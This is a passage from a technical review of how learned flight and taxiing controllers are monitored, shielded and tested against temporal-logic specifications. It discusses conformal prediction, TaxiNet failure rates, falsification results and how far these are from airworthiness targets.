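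In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) used this method to monitor a simulated F-16 during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The formula required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 m for the next two seconds. A recurrent network predicted the altitude, and they calibrated the error in the predicted robustness on 5,680 flights. With δ = 0.05, the resulting error bound, *C*, held on 96 of 100 test flights. The monitor predicts that the aircraft will satisfy the formula only if the predicted robustness is larger than *C*, and all of these predictions were correct.

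They also tried bounding the altitude error separately at each of the 200 time steps. This makes it easier to see which part of a formula is at risk, but the bounds are more conservative. δ must also be divided among the steps, leaving 0.00025 for each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. With either method, a new formula doesn't require a new predictor, because the network predicts the trajectory rather than whether the formula holds. This helps when directives change from flight to flight.

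Real flights usually differ from the simulated ones used for calibration. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to cases where an engineer knows a limit on how different they are. If no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points, the engineer can keep 95% coverage by using roughly the 98th percentile of the errors instead of the 95th. If the change could be 5 points or more, no finite bound gives 95% coverage. It is hard to see how anyone could know such a limit for weather the simulator has never produced.

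A shield itself also changes the flights. *Who Moved My Distribution?* describes this problem for robots moving among other agents. Engineers calibrate with one controller and use the result to build a more cautious one, but the other agents then react differently.

That paper (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) compares it to the chicken-and-egg problem, since a new controller needs new calibration data, which lead to another controller. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes methods that recalibrate after each change and add an allowance for its effect. Even an aircraft flying alone has a version of this problem, because a shield can take it to speeds and throttle settings the policy would never have chosen.

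### The F-16 throttle study

Beirami and Islam put conformal prediction into a shield for a learned policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. The specification covers the last *W* seconds of a run of *T* = 60 seconds:

G[*T*−*W*, *T*](|*V* − *V*₀| / *V*₀ ≤ τ),

where *V* is the airspeed, *V*₀ the commanded airspeed and τ the tolerance. In the easiest test, the aircraft has to stay within 5% of 500 ft per second for the last 10 seconds. The training reward doesn't contain this formula, but it includes a bonus for being within the same 5%.

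They compared three controllers:

- the learned policy alone;
- the policy with a "classical STL shield", which only limits how fast the throttle can move and never evaluates the formula;
- the policy with a conformal shield, which predicts the airspeed for each available throttle setting, allows for the prediction error, and looks for a setting that keeps the worst-case robustness positive.

Each controller flew 20 times at each of four stress levels, with no retraining of the policy. The tolerance tightened as the disturbances grew, although the final window shortened.

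| Stress level | Disturbances | Tolerance and window | Policy alone | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | small throttle-rate limit, slight sensor noise | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | limited throttle range, more delay or noise | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | different aerodynamic model, throttle cap, stronger noise and delay, a change of commanded speed mid-run | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

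At the hardest level, the conformal shield satisfied the formula in 19 runs, the rate limiter in 15 and the policy alone in 12. The improvement over the policy alone is encouraging, but the study didn't test a shield that evaluates the formula without conformal prediction, so it doesn't show how much the error bounds contributed.

The 95% is a test result, not a guarantee from conformal prediction. Beirami and Islam set δ to 0.30, so each bound could be too small 30% of the time. Each bound covers a prediction only a tenth of a second ahead, and the shield predicts six such steps. If the errors were independent, all six would stay within their bounds only about 12% of the time. The calibration flights also came from the unshielded policy in nominal conditions, so the hardest test breaks the assumption behind the bound. The algorithm allows an engineer to enlarge the bound to compensate but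 doesn't require it.

It is also unclear how much of the flying the policy did. In the written procedure, the shield applies the "most permissive" throttle setting that keeps the margin positive, but the paper doesn't define "most permissive". The printed equation picks the setting with the largest margin and doesn't include the policy's proposal, so a shield that followed it would be flying the aircraft itself.

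The simulated aircraft has only two changing states, airspeed and engine power, and otherwise stays in straight and level flight. It can't climb, turn or stall, so the study can't show whether a shield that protects the speed clause would make the aircraft break the altitude floor.

The shield also made the aircraft slower to respond. When the commanded speed fell from 500 to 450 ft per second in nominal conditions, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the policy alone, 4.7 with the rate limiter and 6.3 with the conformal shield. Four extra seconds would hardly matter in the descent directive, which leaves a minute to reach 140 knots. But all three times look optimistic. Even getting within 5% of the new speed in 2.3 seconds takes a deceleration of more than a third of *g*, which seems a lot to get from closing the throttle in level flight.

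### What the pilot sees when a shield acts

Beirami and Islam's shield outputs a throttle setting but no explanation. A pilot would notice only that the aircraft was slow to reach its new speed, and might suspect an engine problem.

A shield for the altitude floor could be more confusing. The policy starts descending early, and the shield levels the aircraft off at 3,050 ft while the policy keeps commanding a descent. When the aircraft passes B, the floor ends and the policy's command takes effect. A pilot who doesn't know about the shield sees the aircraft stop descending for no apparent reason and then start again. A short message such as "holding 3,050 ft until B" would explain both events. The software has the information for this message because the automaton records which clause is active and what will end it.

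Warnings that require the pilot to act need more lead time than a shield does. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a monitor that learns from simulated flights when to tell a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre, and stresses that the alert must leave the pilot time to react. The two-second prediction in Lindemann and colleagues' study would be enough for some automatic responses but not for the turn away from Z.

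Pilots also need to know what happens if they switch the shield off. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a policy trained with a shield may keep choosing unsafe actions, because the shield has always replaced them and so the policy has never learned from their consequences. Such a policy could be more dangerous on its own than one trained without a shield. A cockpit switch should therefore disconnect the policy and the shield together.

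### When no action satisfies the formula

If the model is right and the aircraft starts in the safe set, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield always has a safe action available. A gust, a sensor fault or a new directive can put the aircraft outside the set. For example, if an air traffic controller closes a zone whose edge is ten seconds ahead, a standard-rate turn can't keep the aircraft out, because the turn has to begin 19 seconds before the edge.

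Beirami and Islam's shield then picks the throttle setting with the largest margin, even though that margin is negative. This is reasonable for a single clause about speed, but with several clauses, the largest margin depends on how the engineer scaled feet against knots, and the shield might protect the speed clause at the expense of the zone clause. Ranking the clauses would avoid this, but the pilot or operator has to do it beforehand because nobody can do it in ten seconds.

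Another option is to stop using the policy. Under the Simplex principle, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends for learned controllers, a simpler controller takes over when the learned one can no longer be trusted to stay safe. The backup only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the mission, and it must be simple enough for engineers to verify. It is subject to the same physics as the learned controller, so the switch has to happen while the backup can still avoid the violation.

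Once the aircraft is inside Z, G¬*z* is permanently false, so a shield can't use the formula to choose between leaving and staying. Robustness doesn't help much, because it depends only on the deepest point of the incursion. After that point, a quick exit scores no better than a slow one. The engineer has to add a recovery clause, such as G(*z* → F[0,60] ¬*z*), which requires the aircraft to leave within a minute.

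## How often learned policies violate their specifications

How often a monitor or shield has to act depends on how often the policy would violate the specification without it. Testers can estimate that rate by simulating randomly chosen flights. They can also search for violations directly, which finds failures faster but doesn't give a rate. There is no reliable general figure for learned flight policies, and the published percentages measure things too different to average meaningfully.

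### Random sampling and falsification

To estimate how often a policy violates its specification, testers choose a distribution of conditions, such as crosswinds from 0 to 20 knots, all equally likely. They draw conditions at random, simulate a flight in each, and check the flight against the formula. If 60 of 1,000 simulated descents enter zone Z, the estimated violation rate is 6% for that distribution. The rate would probably be higher with crosswinds of up to 30 knots.

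Falsification uses robustness to decide which flight to simulate next. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) defines it as a search for the starting state and inputs that make robustness as low as possible. The search stops once robustness is negative. Suppose the aircraft clears zone Z by 400 m in calm air, by 250 m in a 10-knot crosswind and by 90 m in a 20-knot crosswind. A search might try 25 knots next and find a violation on the fourth flight. One violation in four flights doesn't imply a violation rate of 25%, because the search picked stronger winds each time to lower robustness.

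Papers on falsification report a "falsification rate", but this is the share of searches that found a violation, and it depends heavily on which formulas the researchers chose. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) ran searches on four models, including a quadcopter and an F-16, and picked the formulas so that 55 to 90% of searches would find a violation.

A search that finds no violations is weak evidence of safety. In one test, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues searched for violations of a rule that a simulated car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Their method found none in ten searches of up to 100 simulations each, while an older tool found one every time, after about nine simulations on average. Similarly, Shoouri and colleagues' search found no violations in landings that began on the glide path, but that doesn't establish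 that the violation rate is zero.

### Boeing's taxiing system

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports both random sampling and targeted tests of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into steering commands, so only the perception is learned.

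Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline at all times. The researchers also wanted to test starts up to 8 m to the side, so they gave the aircraft ten seconds to reach the centreline. With *d* for its distance from the centreline in metres, and each run lasting 30 seconds, the formula was

F[0,10] G(*d* ≤ 1.5).

The tests ran in X-Plane. Each run began at a random time between 6 am and 6 pm, with one of six cloud types and a one-in-three chance of rain. The aircraft started somewhere along a 2,000 m stretch of runway, pointing up to 30 degrees away from the centreline. The aircraft could satisfy the formula from every one of these positions.

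TaxiNet satisfied the formula in 55.2% of just over 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The sampling error on the 55.2% figure is about 1.5 percentage points.

Boeing had not told the researchers which images it used for training, so they didn't know in advance where the network would be weak. (They later trained their own copy with Boeing's settings, and the published figures come from that copy.) Plotting the results against each condition revealed three main problems:

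- **Early morning.** The network consistently failed in dim light.
- **A runway intersection.** Another runway crosses this one about 1,450 m along and hides its markings. Aircraft that started near there typically veered off the runway.
- **Shadows.** Results were erratic on clear afternoons, although the light was good. The aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.

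They also reran the failures using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the formula every time, so the network's errors had caused all of those failures.

The 55.2% figure depends on the mix of test conditions as well as the network. Almost every late-morning run satisfied the formula, so a test limited to those hours would have made the same network look close to perfect.

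The researchers then retrained the network on new images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Version | Satisfied the formula | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on images from random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on images spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

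The first two retrained versions satisfied the formula about equally often, with a one-point difference that is within sampling error. But one left the runway more than six times as often as the other. Drifting 1.6 m from the centreline and driving onto the grass count equally as failures in the satisfaction rate, so anyone choosing between these networks would also need the rate of leaving the runway.

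Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The version trained with extra images did better near the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other retrained versions. The training images came from conditions much like those of the test, so these figures may not hold at another airport. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for deployment.

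### TaxiNet since 2020

Researchers have since used versions of TaxiNet mainly to try out verification methods, and have changed the requirement. For *SAVER* (2024), they corrupted the camera images and found that an aircraft starting 5 m off the centreline couldn't get to within 1 m of it with 90% probability. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), the aircraft fails only if it is more than 8 m from the centreline or its heading is more than 35 degrees off.

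An aircraft that taxis 3 m left of the centreline for the whole run would violate Boeing's requirement and *SAVER*'s but satisfy the other two, so none of these results can update the 55.2%.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated version of the taxiing task to study shields that allow for perception errors. A small version of the network also appears in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). The taxiing system was still a benchmark in November 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). In this benchmark, a second neural network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, and the tools check whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear approximation. The check covers one output at a time, so it doesn't show how often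 the aircraft would stay near the centreline.

### A learned quadcopter controller

In TaxiNet the steering was handwritten. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, tested controllers that were learned by trial and error. Their simulated drone, a Crazyflie, received a series of target rotation rates in pitch, roll and yaw. They used a version of STL to score how well it followed each one. If the target changes by an amount *s* to a new value *q*, and *x* is the measured rate, one of their requirements is

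G[0.25,0.5](|*x* − *q*| < 0.05*s*).

This means the error is less than 5% of the change throughout the period from a quarter to half a second after the change. They also measured whether the drone came within 5% of the target in the first half second, and whether it overshot by more than 10% of the change. The table compares their best network trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm to two conventional controllers. Each figure is the percentage of targets for which the drone met the requirement.

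| Controller and conditions | Reached the target | Settled near it | Didn't overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie's own controller | 7.7% | 3.4% | 94.9% |
| Faster conventional controller | 70.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Learned controller | 97.4% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Learned controller, gusts up to 10 m/s | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Learned controller, one motor losing up to 20% of its power | 94.2% | 81.6% | 92.9% |
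| Faster conventional controller, same motor fault | 58.2% | 2.9% | 94.0% |

The learned controller did much better overall, and gusts hardly affected it. The drone's own controller settled near only 3.4% of its targets, yet people routinely fly Crazyflies with it. Bernini and colleagues think its designers made it slow on purpose, because quick changes in pitch and roll can make the drone lose height. Many violations may only mean that the thresholds don't match the controller's purpose, as with the two human crews who broke the landing specification's speed bound.

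The percentages would also look worse if they were calculated per run. Each 20-second run contains about 30 targets. If overshoots were independent, a controller that avoided them on 96.6% of targets would complete only about 35% of runs without one. The true share is probably higher, since overshoots are likely to cluster in the harder runs.

Selection may also have made the network look better than it is. Bernini and colleagues tried 240 combinations of algorithm, network size and inputs, saved 30 versions of each, and scored all 7,200 on 100 runs. Luck probably improved the best version's score a little, and measuring how much would require a fresh set of runs.

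Training with motor faults didn't help. When a motor lost power, a network trained that way settled near its target 79.0% of the time, slightly less often than the network trained without faults.

### Searching for an F-16 crash

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition, compares falsification tools on shared models. One model is a simulated F-16 that starts in a dive, with its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon and its wings banked 36 to 51 degrees. An automatic system has to pull it out of the dive. The requirement is G[0,15](altitude > 0), which means the aircraft must not crash within 15 seconds.

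*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools found a crash in all ten of their searches, needing an average of between 46 and 389 simulations, depending on the tool. If a tool chose dives at random, an average of 46 simulations per crash would suggest that one dive in 46 ends in a crash. A tool that learns from earlier simulations doesn't choose dives at random, so its average can't be used to estimate how often dives end in a crash.

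Part-X, another method in the competition, estimates what share of the starting conditions leads to a violation. It found no crash, and its 95% confidence interval for the share was zero to zero. But other tools had found crashes in the same range of dives. If a particular dive ends below ground level, very similar dives presumably do too, so the share must be above zero, even if it is tiny. The competition's software for checking results doesn't yet cover the F-16 model, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement.

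Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues let language models choose the dives. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini found a crash on its first simulation in all ten searches. It was given the names of the inputs, and the steepest dive is an obvious one to try. But a smaller model that was given only numbered inputs needed just 3.3 simulations on average to find one, perhaps because it tried extreme values early.

Their comparison lists random sampling as never finding the crash. That entry may only mean the result is missing, because Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023) note in *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* that nobody had tested random sampling on the F-16 model that year.

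None of these results measure learned flight policies. Engineers designed the F-16's recovery system by hand, and the competition's neural-network controllers run a levitating magnet and a steam condenser.

### What a clean record proves

Recent papers on learned flight controllers often report few violations or none. How much that proves depends on the number of flights. If a policy violates its specification on a share *p* of flights, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

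*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a learned policy completes *n* flights without a violation, its violation rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, the chance of *n* flights without a violation would have been less than 5%.

| Flights without a violation | Violation rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |

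In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), learned controllers consistently met their targets for settling time, overshoot and final error across 100 simulated trials. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. Wang and colleagues flew their warehouse drone ten times for each formula, so the drone might violate a formula on a quarter of flights even if it satisfied that formula all ten times.

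*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a 3 m ceiling and between two walls 2 m apart. The loop's ideal path goes through the ceiling. The researchers trained the policy several times, and none of the resulting policies broke a limit in any sampled episode. As with the other results that showed no violations, the bound this puts on the violation rate depends on the number of episodes.

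When some runs fail, the range of plausible success rates can be wide. In the hardest test in Beirami and Islam's F-16 throttle study, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to 99.9%. The rate limiter succeeded in 15, which is consistent with a rate from 51% to 91%. The difference between them could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.18 on Fisher's exact test). The shield's lead over the policy alone, which succeeded in 12, is harder to explain by chance (*p* ≈ 0.02).

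These calculations cover only the conditions that the testers sampled. Four thousand late-morning runs without a failure would have put TaxiNet's estimated failure rate below 0.1% without testing how it handles afternoon shadows.

### Why rates from different studies don't combine

These studies count different things, so averaging their percentages would not give a meaningful violation rate for learned policies.

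| Study | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 30-second runs, many from difficult starting positions |
| Bernini and colleagues | target rotation rates, about 30 per run |
| Beirami and Islam | 60-second runs, with only the last 5 to 10 seconds scored |
| Wang and colleagues | flights, ten for each of many formulas |
| Meng and Fan | short segments of a run |
| Khandait and colleagues | searches for a violation |

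The violation rate can depend heavily on how long each run lasts. A policy that violates its specification in 1% of 30-second runs would do so in about 18% of ten-minute flights, if violations were equally likely throughout. The formulas also differ in strictness, as the four versions of the taxiing requirement show, and studies use different mixes of weather, faults and starting positions.

A fair comparison of policies requires testing each with the same formula, distribution of conditions and flight length. Fremont and colleagues could compare their four networks because they used the same test for all of them.

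### Airworthiness targets

For large airliners, guidance from the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, limits how often a system failure may occur based on how serious it would be. A major failure noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload. A hazardous one could seriously injure or kill a few people, and a catastrophic one would usually destroy the aircraft. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to each limit.

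| Failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The best version of TaxiNet left the runway in 0.5% of 30-second runs, or about 0.6 times per hour of taxiing. That is around 60,000 times the allowed rate of major failures. Many runs started well off the centreline and pointing away from it, so the rate in normal taxiing would be lower, but better starting positions seem unlikely to close a gap that large.

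The limits also don't apply to every violation of a formula. Flying at 146 knots breaks the speed clause of the descent directive, but no regulator would call it a system failure. Somebody has to decide how serious it is to violate each clause before comparing the violation rate with a target.

Simulators can supply many flight hours. *pacSTL* (2025) simulated 1,500 five-second flights of a quadrotor with a conventional controller in about six seconds of computing time, roughly 1,200 times faster than real time. At that speed, a thousand computers could simulate 3 billion hours in about 100 days. But the simulator would have to be accurate about events that happen once in a billion hours. For example, X-Plane with shadows switched off would have missed TaxiNet's afternoon failures no matter how many hours it ran.

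Engineers estimate how often a conventional aircraft will fail by combining the failure rates of its separate parts, not by testing it for 3 billion hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. For software, regulators mostly ask for evidence of a careful development process instead of a measured failure rate. A second copy of a neural network adds little protection, because a shadow that confuses one copy will probably confuse the other.

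A separate backup controller is more promising. Suppose a learned policy would cause a catastrophic violation once every 1,000 flight hours without intervention, and the backup fails to prevent one in a million of these. The combined system would meet the limit of one per billion flight hours. Testers would need about 3 million successful rescues in simulation, which is far more manageable than 3 billion flight hours. This calculation assumes that whatever causes the policy to fail, such as a navigation error, doesn't also cause the backup to fail.
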